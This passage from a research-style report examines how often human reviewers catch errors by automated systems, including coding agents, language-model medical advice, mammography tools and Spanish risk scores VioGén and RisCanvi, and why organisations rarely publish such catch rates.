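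| Produced evidence of the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested the code against a specific requirement it might have broken. Most of these participants could still have looked diligent in an activity log.

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when people had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the bad code in this study. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was a little more useful. Of the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they resolved.

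### Wrong advice from language models

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got the model's ordinary advice. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's advice for three of the six cases. Physicians who got the erroneous advice reasoned less accurately, although all had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

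The trial compares the quality of the two groups' reasoning, which can't be converted into a catch rate. The physicians could also choose whether to consult the model, and one who never opened its advice would have avoided the inserted errors without catching any. The trial also doesn't show that the training was useless, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a more general difficulty in judging advice.

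Physicians can also gain little from a model that is usually right. In a trial with 50 physicians, the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians wrote their own prompts and may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%, so the gap between 76% and 92% is not a false override rate.

### The figures compared

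The next table lists the studies that report a catch or correction rate. Its last three rows show experiments already described in earlier sections. An asterisk marks a correction rate, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Reviewers and errors | Machine wrong in | Catch rate | False override rate | Right without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers, wrong "mandatory" labels | – | 43% | under 34% | – |
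| Inexperienced radiologists, mammogram categories | 30% | 20%* | 20% | – |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, same task | 30% | 25%* | 19% | – |
| Very experienced radiologists, same task | 30% | 46%* | 18% | – |
| Inexperienced readers, false aneurysm alarms | 50% | 23% | – | 63% |
| Moderately experienced readers, same task | 50% | 47% | – | 60% |
| Very experienced readers, same task | 50% | 63% | – | 63% |
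| Breast-screening readers, cancers missed by the AI | – | 39% | – | 71% |
| Clinicians, false readings of atrial fibrillation | – | about 75% | – | – |
| Students, tissue samples | 17% | 78% | – | 93% |
| Coding-agent users, silent defects | 33% | 39%* | – | – |
| Students, false directives in a flight simulator | 6% | 35% | – | – |
| Lay people, advice on used cars | 25% | 36% to 42% | 25% to 30% | – |
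| Experts, ratings of teaching videos | – | 44% | 10% | – |

Reviewers caught less than half of the errors in most rows, but averaging the catch rates would be misleading because the rows count different things. A radiologist had to name the right category, while an aneurysm reader only had to reject a false alarm. Some rows also lack a false override rate, without which the catch rate is hard to interpret. The hotline workers and the teaching experts caught almost the same share of errors, but the experts overrode far fewer correct outputs and were much better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

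### Visible and hidden errors

The coding study gives the clearest evidence that the share of errors caught depends on the error itself, because the same group of people used the same agent throughout. About 12 participants had a chance to find each silent defect. One of 12 resolved the hardest defect, and nine of 12 resolved the easiest.

The hardest error to catch was in a program that merged overlapping class times. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the program also merged back-to-back classes. Only a test with one class starting at the exact minute another ended would have exposed the mistake. The easiest error to catch was in a billing program that ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

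Even with so few attempts, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 95% interval runs from about 0% to 38% for the hardest defect and from 43% to 95% for the easiest. People's average confidence was only slightly lower on the hardest task (4.1 out of 5) than on the easiest (4.5), so it was little help in recognizing when they might have missed a defect.

Participants readily identified the defect when a failed check and a comment exposed it. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If it is real, reviewers check the next case carefully after an obvious machine error, but relax after one correct result.

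### Access to independent evidence

Even when the fault fed zeros to the scoring tool, hotline workers could find the correct information in the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was an important reason for the workers' success. It may also help explain why they handled low scores so well. A family with a long history of referrals might get a low score because the tool read part of that history as zero, but the worker could still see the full history.

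The tool showed only a score, without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing the inputs might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have led workers to think they no longer needed to open the records, and so to catch fewer errors. Their data can't show which would have happened.

Radiologists followed wrong automated suggestions even though they could see the whole mammogram, probably because choosing a BI-RADS category takes much more judgement than comparing two colours. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

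A second opinion from another machine may add little independent evidence. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. It recommended starting HIV drugs too early and relying on medication to lower the pressure in the skull, either of which could have seriously harmed the patient. When they asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, it approved both recommendations and described the plan as consistent with clinical guidelines. Newer models may well detect these errors, but two models trained on much the same text can still share a mistake, and a reviewer may take their agreement as confirmation.

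Some participants in the coding study asked the agent to check its own work or to write the tests. This could work if they understood what the tests covered. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same word in both capitals and lower case, tested that case themselves, and found the defect.

### Expertise

More experienced reviewers caught more errors in all three studies that compared levels of experience. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong BI-RADS suggestions as inexperienced radiologists did. In the coding study, beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

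Experience with AI tools didn't have the same benefit. Participants who often used coding agents resolved silent defects no more often than those who seldom did. The physicians who took a 20-hour course on AI also followed wrong advice. Both results suggest that knowing the subject may matter more than knowing about the tool. For example, a programmer who has written billing software will probably think of refunds whether or not she has used coding agents much.

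Experts may catch more machine errors because they are better at the task, or because they are less willing to give up a good answer when the program disagrees. The aneurysm study suggests the second explanation, because the three groups did about equally well without AI. An organisation that tested junior readers only on unaided cases might therefore conclude that they were ready to supervise the program, even though they were the ones most likely to follow its false alarms.

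Reviewers may also lose the expertise they built on the job. The hotline workers had learned to assess calls before the scoring tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch as many errors. Sánchez describes an early sign of a similar problem in medicine. At four Polish clinics, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI was in routine use and in 22.4% of them afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

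### Time

Coding participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Part of this difference is the time it takes to repair a defect and test the repair, so making everyone spend 11 minutes would probably not raise every catch rate to that of the successful group.

The individual tasks are another reason for caution, because more time helps only if the reviewer thinks of the right thing to test. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the back-to-back classes, which almost nobody fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the refunds, which most people fixed.

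On tasks where participants resolved the silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, though the logs don't show this. A manager who used keystrokes to measure careful review would have favoured the people who missed the defect.

Time pressure seems to make reviewers defer more to the machine. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly. Some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when rushed. Others said they did so when little was at stake or when the AI had already done well several times. Readers in the mammography experiment spent less time on each image as the session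 went on, according to RSNA, although practice alone could explain that.

### Why the figures don't transfer

The 39% from the coding study is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, so a software company with a different mix of errors could see a different rate. Suppose the company's agent makes only two kinds of mistake, and its reviewers catch them at the same rates as the study's participants caught the hardest and easiest defects. If 70% of the mistakes are the hard kind, the reviewers will correct 28% of all the mistakes. If 70% are the easy kind, they will correct 55%. The company would have to know its own mix of errors to use the study's results, and an audit that revealed the mix would also show how many errors its reviewers had missed.

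The result also depends on the reference standard. Allegheny's 43% could be higher or lower if the county instead counted labelled calls in which the child was safe.

Most of the experiments also made errors far more common than they would be at work, which tends to make them easier to catch. But participants had less reason to check, since they had no patient to protect and no code to maintain afterwards. One participant in the coding study admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. It's hard to say which effect is larger. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also points out that doctors in most trials of language models worked from written cases rather than live consultations. A patient in the room can supply information that contradicts the model's advice, but also takes up attention the doctor might have used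 to check that advice.

The catch rate can change within a single session. After the first three coding tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may also have contributed, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

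## Why do organisations rarely report the figure?

Experiments are a poor guide to how many errors a particular police force or hospital catches, so the most useful catch rate would be the organisation's own. When organisations publish figures about human review, they usually publish something other than the catch rate. Two risk-scoring systems in Spain are good examples because officials, auditors and journalists have all released figures on them.

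### Two Spanish risk scores

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to identify victims of domestic violence who are likely to be attacked again. An officer asks the woman questions, and the software turns her answers into a risk level, from none to extreme, which largely determines how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule the software, but officials say officers accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from The New York Times).

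This gives an overall override rate (*o*) of about 5%, but the figure may be very old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. It also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit that reconstructed the system from outside. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the auditors had limited data. Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026) still cites the figure, although the government had already announced a major overhaul of the system, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 5% may therefore not describe how police use the current version.

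Martínez Cristóbal adds that officers may raise a score but never lower it. The 5% therefore consists entirely of increases, and the catch rate for scores that are too high is zero by design. The rule may be sensible, since a score that is too low can lead to a death. But if a catch rate covered both kinds of error, officers would be blamed for mistakes they have no power to correct.

Spain's Interior Ministry also releases some data on outcomes. About 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported being harmed again. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, The New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These figures show that some low scores were wrong, but they can't show how often officers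 noticed such errors, because a review of killings leaves out the women whose scores an officer raised in time.

The second system, RisCanvi, estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, harm themselves or cause other trouble. About 750 staff use it, and 100 of them are validators, who decide whether its risk level fits the information entered. Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, said that the validators' level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He told the newspaper El País that staff change only 1% of assessments, as Pascual (2021) reported in *RisCanvi*. Both statements can be true, but the first would also fit an override rate of 5%, five times the second. Neither figure would include cases where a psychologist disagreed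 with the level and changed it by revising her answers about, say, the prisoner's impulsivity. Staff could easily do this because they supply many of the answers themselves, and it would be hard to count how often they did.

Figures on RisCanvi's errors also exist, but people have misread them. An official report from 2014 gave a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. AlgorithmWatch and El País both explained the 77% as the share of prisoners rated medium or high risk who went on to reoffend, but sensitivity is the share of reoffenders who had received one of those ratings. Another researcher used the same data to show that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong, which would be impossible if 77% of them had been right. The three figures are consistent if about 11% of the prisoners reoffended, in which case the tool was wrong about roughly 41% of all prisoners.

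A later audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), followed people from their release in 2015 until 2020. RisCanvi's full version had rated 81% of those who reoffended as medium or low risk, and 6% of those who didn't as high risk. About 29% of the whole group reoffended. If we count every medium or low rating as a prediction that the person wouldn't reoffend, the error base rate (*e*) was roughly 28%.

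The catch rate can't exceed *o/e*, so if staff change 1% of ratings, they catch at most about 4% of the wrong ones, and if they change 5%, they catch at most about 18%. These limits are rough, because Camps was describing all assessments and the audit covered the last ones before release. Much reoffending is also unpredictable, so even excellent staff might catch few of these errors. Still, official figures already show that overrides don't correct most of RisCanvi's wrong forecasts.

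### Figures from other fields

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, its possible error rate, and how many decisions they reversed after complaints. The error rate corresponds to *e*, but in many cases no person reviewed the software's decision, so nobody could have overridden it. Reversals after complaints have the same limits as the benefits appeals discussed earlier. So do health insurers' reversals of denied claims on appeal, and the original denial may not have involved a machine. If the maker of a coding agent reports the share of permission requests that users approve, subtracting it from 100% gives *o*.

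Hospitals come closer to the figure when they audit overridden drug warnings, such as those overridden by the 62 prescribers described earlier. But these audits measure only override precision, because they don't include the warnings that doctors obeyed.

Banks have monitored overrides of credit scores for decades. They usually distinguish "low-side" overrides, approving someone whose score is too low, from "high-side" overrides, rejecting someone whose score is high enough. Suppose loan officers make 200 low-side overrides and 170 of those borrowers repay. Then 85% of the overrides were justified, judged by repayment. But if the officers also turned down 5,000 other applicants whose scores were too low, the bank doesn't know how many of them would have repaid, so it can't calculate what share of the wrong declines its officers caught. This is the selective labels problem from the bail studies.

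| Published figure | What it gives | Why it isn't a catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of VioGén or RisCanvi scores that staff keep | *o* | No check of which scores were wrong |
| Accuracy of RisCanvi or of automated moderation | *e* | No record of what reviewers did with the errors |
| Repeat harm after low VioGén scores | Part of *e* | No count of errors that officers corrected |
| Reversals on complaint or appeal | None of the four rates | Leaves out people who didn't object |
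| Audits of overridden drug warnings | Override precision | No check of obeyed warnings |
| Repayment after low-side credit overrides | Precision of those overrides | No outcomes for applicants the bank declined |

None of these gives the false override rate (*f*) either. The clearest exception is airport security, where managers have long measured how many planted threats screeners detect.

### Cost, delay and scattered records

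The officials quoted above didn't explain why they gave no catch rate, so most explanations are partly inference. The explanation with the best evidence is a lack of resources. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that deciding whether a former prisoner has reoffended means applying a complex set of legal rules. For example, a return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence doesn't count. The work is slow, and the prison service lacks the resources to do it regularly. Without knowing who has reoffended, the service can't measure how often the tool is wrong or how many of its errors staff catch.

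But Singh and Castillo also found a way to label releases without having experts judge every case. They turned the legal rules into a program, had specialists check random samples of its answers, and corrected it until its answers matched the specialists'. They then used it to label about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data contain. An organisation could use the same labels to calculate a catch rate, provided it had also kept the tool's original ratings and the staff's changes.

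Delay is harder to fix. RisCanvi's labels cover the five years after release, so nobody could finish judging its ratings of people released in 2019 until 2024. By then the staff and the software may have changed. Some offences also never enter the data. Dribia Data Research found that the records on released prisoners left out crimes committed on leave or parole, because that data was technically difficult to collect.

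With VioGén, a successful override can also remove the evidence that it was needed. Suppose officers raise the scores of 100 women who would otherwise have been attacked, and the extra protection prevents 60 of the attacks. Judged by outcomes, only 40 of the 100 overrides look justified, although all of them were. The more attacks the protection prevents, the fewer overrides look justified. Experts could instead judge from the original file whether the low score was reasonable, but this again takes up their time.

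The data needed to calculate the figure can also be split between organisations. In the case of RisCanvi, which academics and prison staff designed for the government, the prison administration held the assessments and a separate research centre held the outcomes for released prisoners. The auditors needed an extended version of the centre's data before they could match the two. The software had no documentation, and any question about it had to go to one consultant at an outside supplier. These problems could be worse with commercial software if the vendor keeps the records of each model version and the customer keeps the final decisions, but this is an inference.

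A shortage of errors is a weaker explanation, since RisCanvi makes many errors on any of the figures above. It fits better where the machine is very accurate or where an organisation cares most about rare disasters. For example, killings are a tiny fraction of VioGén's cases, so a catch rate for those alone would have a very wide confidence interval.

### Staff, liability and consistency

Staff may resist a measurement that could become a personal score, though I know of no direct evidence that this kept a catch rate from being reported for either Spanish system. Martínez Cristóbal argues that an employee who departs from the algorithm has to justify it in writing and takes the blame if things go wrong, while one who follows it can point to the protocol. A catch rate would add a penalty for following the algorithm. Publishing only team results would ease the worry about personal scores.

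Staff may agree with a machine they don't trust. An Eticas audit found that many people who work with RisCanvi distrust it and have no training in how it works, according to Euronews (2024). If those people also accept at least 95% of its ratings, fear of blame or lack of time may matter more than trust in it. A low override rate alone can't establish that police submit to the machine, although Martínez Cristóbal treats VioGén's 5% rate as evidence that they do.

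Organisations may also stay silent because a low catch rate would embarrass them and help people sue them. Since 2018, Eticas has repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit of VioGén. Eticas says the ministry received the idea well but took no action. Fear of bad results could explain this, but so could ordinary bureaucratic inertia. The Catalan government, by contrast, commissioned the Dribia audit, which found that RisCanvi's short version had failed to flag any of the cases in which prisoners went on to break the terms of their sentence. The government keeps the audit in its public archive, so it evidently isn't hiding every bad figure.

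The simplest explanation may be that nobody asked for it. Dribia was commissioned to assess the algorithm's results and biases and propose a better model. Its stated aims didn't include measuring how well staff corrected the algorithm. The auditors recommended a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months, which would give *e* but not *c*. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* quotes government sources who put the tool's "level of success" at 75% to 80%, which also measures the tool and not the staff who review it.

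Camps also told El País that one benefit of RisCanvi was that it unified the criteria staff use. A 1% override rate looks like success to an organisation that bought a tool to make decisions more consistent, so its managers have little reason to wonder whether staff missed errors in the other 99%. This is also an inference, but it would explain why officials readily volunteer the agreement rate.

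### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act counts tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs.

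An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even once they apply, neither article will require anyone to measure a catch rate. The Act does require developers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which is closer to *e*.

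Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can generally avoid this rule by having a person make the decision, as long as that person is really involved. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that this leaves a "big hole" for RisCanvi, because the administration officially makes the decision. That also makes it hard for a prisoner to appeal against the algorithm's rating.

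A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole. The case concerned scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. An organisation that publishes a 99% acceptance rate may therefore help people argue that the score determined the decision. A high catch rate would help the organisation's defence by showing that reviewers reject the score when it is wrong. Only organisations that expect a low catch rate, or don't know what to expect, have a legal reason to avoid measuring it.

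In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to reject a recommendation and must weigh it up. If they routinely agree with the machine and can't show that they assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated. A catch rate would be good evidence of whether human involvement is meaningful, but the guidance doesn't require one. An organisation can try to satisfy the guidance with training records, written procedures and reviewers' notes, even if its reviewers miss most errors.

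### Does required oversight make matters worse?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws, that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works. When they mentioned research on how people use algorithms, they usually expressed reservations, especially about over-reliance.

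He argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require of them. He also argues that because governments rely on the policies anyway, requiring human review makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output, even though she had little chance of spotting the error.

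People sometimes catch enough errors to be useful, so the first step is too strong if it denies this. Allegheny County's hotline workers adjusted well to scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers' decisions matched the correctly calculated scores better than the scores on the screen. But these workers had independent records and experience from before the tool existed. Their success is evidence for human review under those conditions, and a law that merely requires a human reviewer doesn't guarantee either one.

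Green's second step applies even if reviewers catch some mistakes, because a government with excellent reviewers could still be wrong to approve a tool without checking. He therefore proposes "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had approval. The agency couldn't use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights, however good the reviewers were.

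Other researchers accept much of the criticism but want to design oversight better. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they agree that bad design can leave people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent. They propose adding layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. The second group would measure the catch rate, because a radiologist correcting one report can't know what share of errors she and her colleagues miss. Someone with access to an audit could find out and change the workflow.

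Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied reviewers' working conditions. They cite a proposal by Sterz and others that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise problems, control over their own actions and the right intentions. They gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

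Those preferences are useful for designing a job that people can bear to do, but the workshops weren't meant to test whether following them raises the catch rate. A reviewer who looks only at borderline grades will miss high-confidence mistakes in the others. An organisation could test this by trying the new design with half its reviewers and comparing their catch rates and false override rates with those of the other half.

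Green and the designers disagree less than they seem to about evidence, since both would want to know whether review works. Green would require the agency to prove that it does before using the algorithm, which I think is the right default for prisons or child welfare. But a catch rate measured before launch can become outdated once real cases arrive or the model changes, so the agency would also need to measure it regularly afterwards.

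### The smallest useful report

An organisation could answer the question on one page. Here is what Team A's might contain, using the earlier audit of its 10,000 cases.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases covered | 10,000 reviewed recommendations, with dates and model version |
| Reference standard | Specialists judging blind from the file as it stood before the decision |
| Sampling method | All 500 overrides and a random 500 of the 9,500 accepted cases |
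| Error base rate (*e*) | 4.0% (95% interval 3.4% to 5.1%) |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 81% (62% to 94%) |
| False override rate (*f*) | 1.9% (1.9% across the whole interval for misses) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 76 (21 to 194) |

The report should also separate serious errors from trivial ones. Prisoners assessed with the short version of RisCanvi broke the terms of their sentence after fewer than 1% of assessments, so the tool could miss all of these violations and still be wrong in only about 4% of cases. A catch rate that combined those misses with false alarms would be hard to interpret.

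Estimating the catch rate for serious errors takes more data, though. Suppose 20 of Team A's 320 catches were serious, and so was one of the four misses in the audit sample. That one miss represents 19 serious misses overall, which gives a catch rate of 51% for serious errors, with an interval from about 16% to 98%. The organisation should publish that interval anyway, then audit more of the cases likely to contain serious errors or plant serious errors in the queue.

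Differences between groups of people can also be lost in an overall catch rate. If reviewers catch 255 of 300 errors affecting citizens and 65 of 100 affecting foreigners, the overall rate is 80%, but the group rates are 85% and 65%. When AlgorithmWatch asked about RisCanvi, there were no statistics on its performance for women or foreigners. The later audit compared such groups and found that the short version made proportionally more errors in predicting reoffending by foreigners.

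### How a target could be gamed

Once managers have a target for the catch rate, they can reach it without protecting anybody. The crudest way is to override more of everything, which would show up as a higher false override rate. A subtler way is to leave obvious errors in the machine unfixed. Suppose 200 of Team A's 400 errors are so obvious that reviewers always catch them. If the developers fix those, reviewers catch 120 of the remaining 200, and the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, although the same 80 errors get through and reviewers have less to correct. If the developers instead add another 200 obvious errors, the catch rate rises to 87%. The report should therefore include the number of wrong recommendations accepted, which stays at 80 in all three cases.

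Managers could also raise the catch rate by taking difficult cases out of review. Suppose one type of case contains 80 errors, of which reviewers catch 20 and miss 60, and they miss another 20 errors in all other cases. If the software starts approving the first type automatically, the reviewers' catch rate rises to 94%, but the total number of uncaught errors also rises, from 80 to 100. The report therefore has to include errors in cases that nobody reviewed.

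The reference standard is another weak point, because an organisation that counts only undeniable errors will leave out many of the subtle ones its reviewers missed. It could set the standard before the measurement period begins and have an outside auditor draw the sample after it ends, when nobody can change how they handled the chosen cases.
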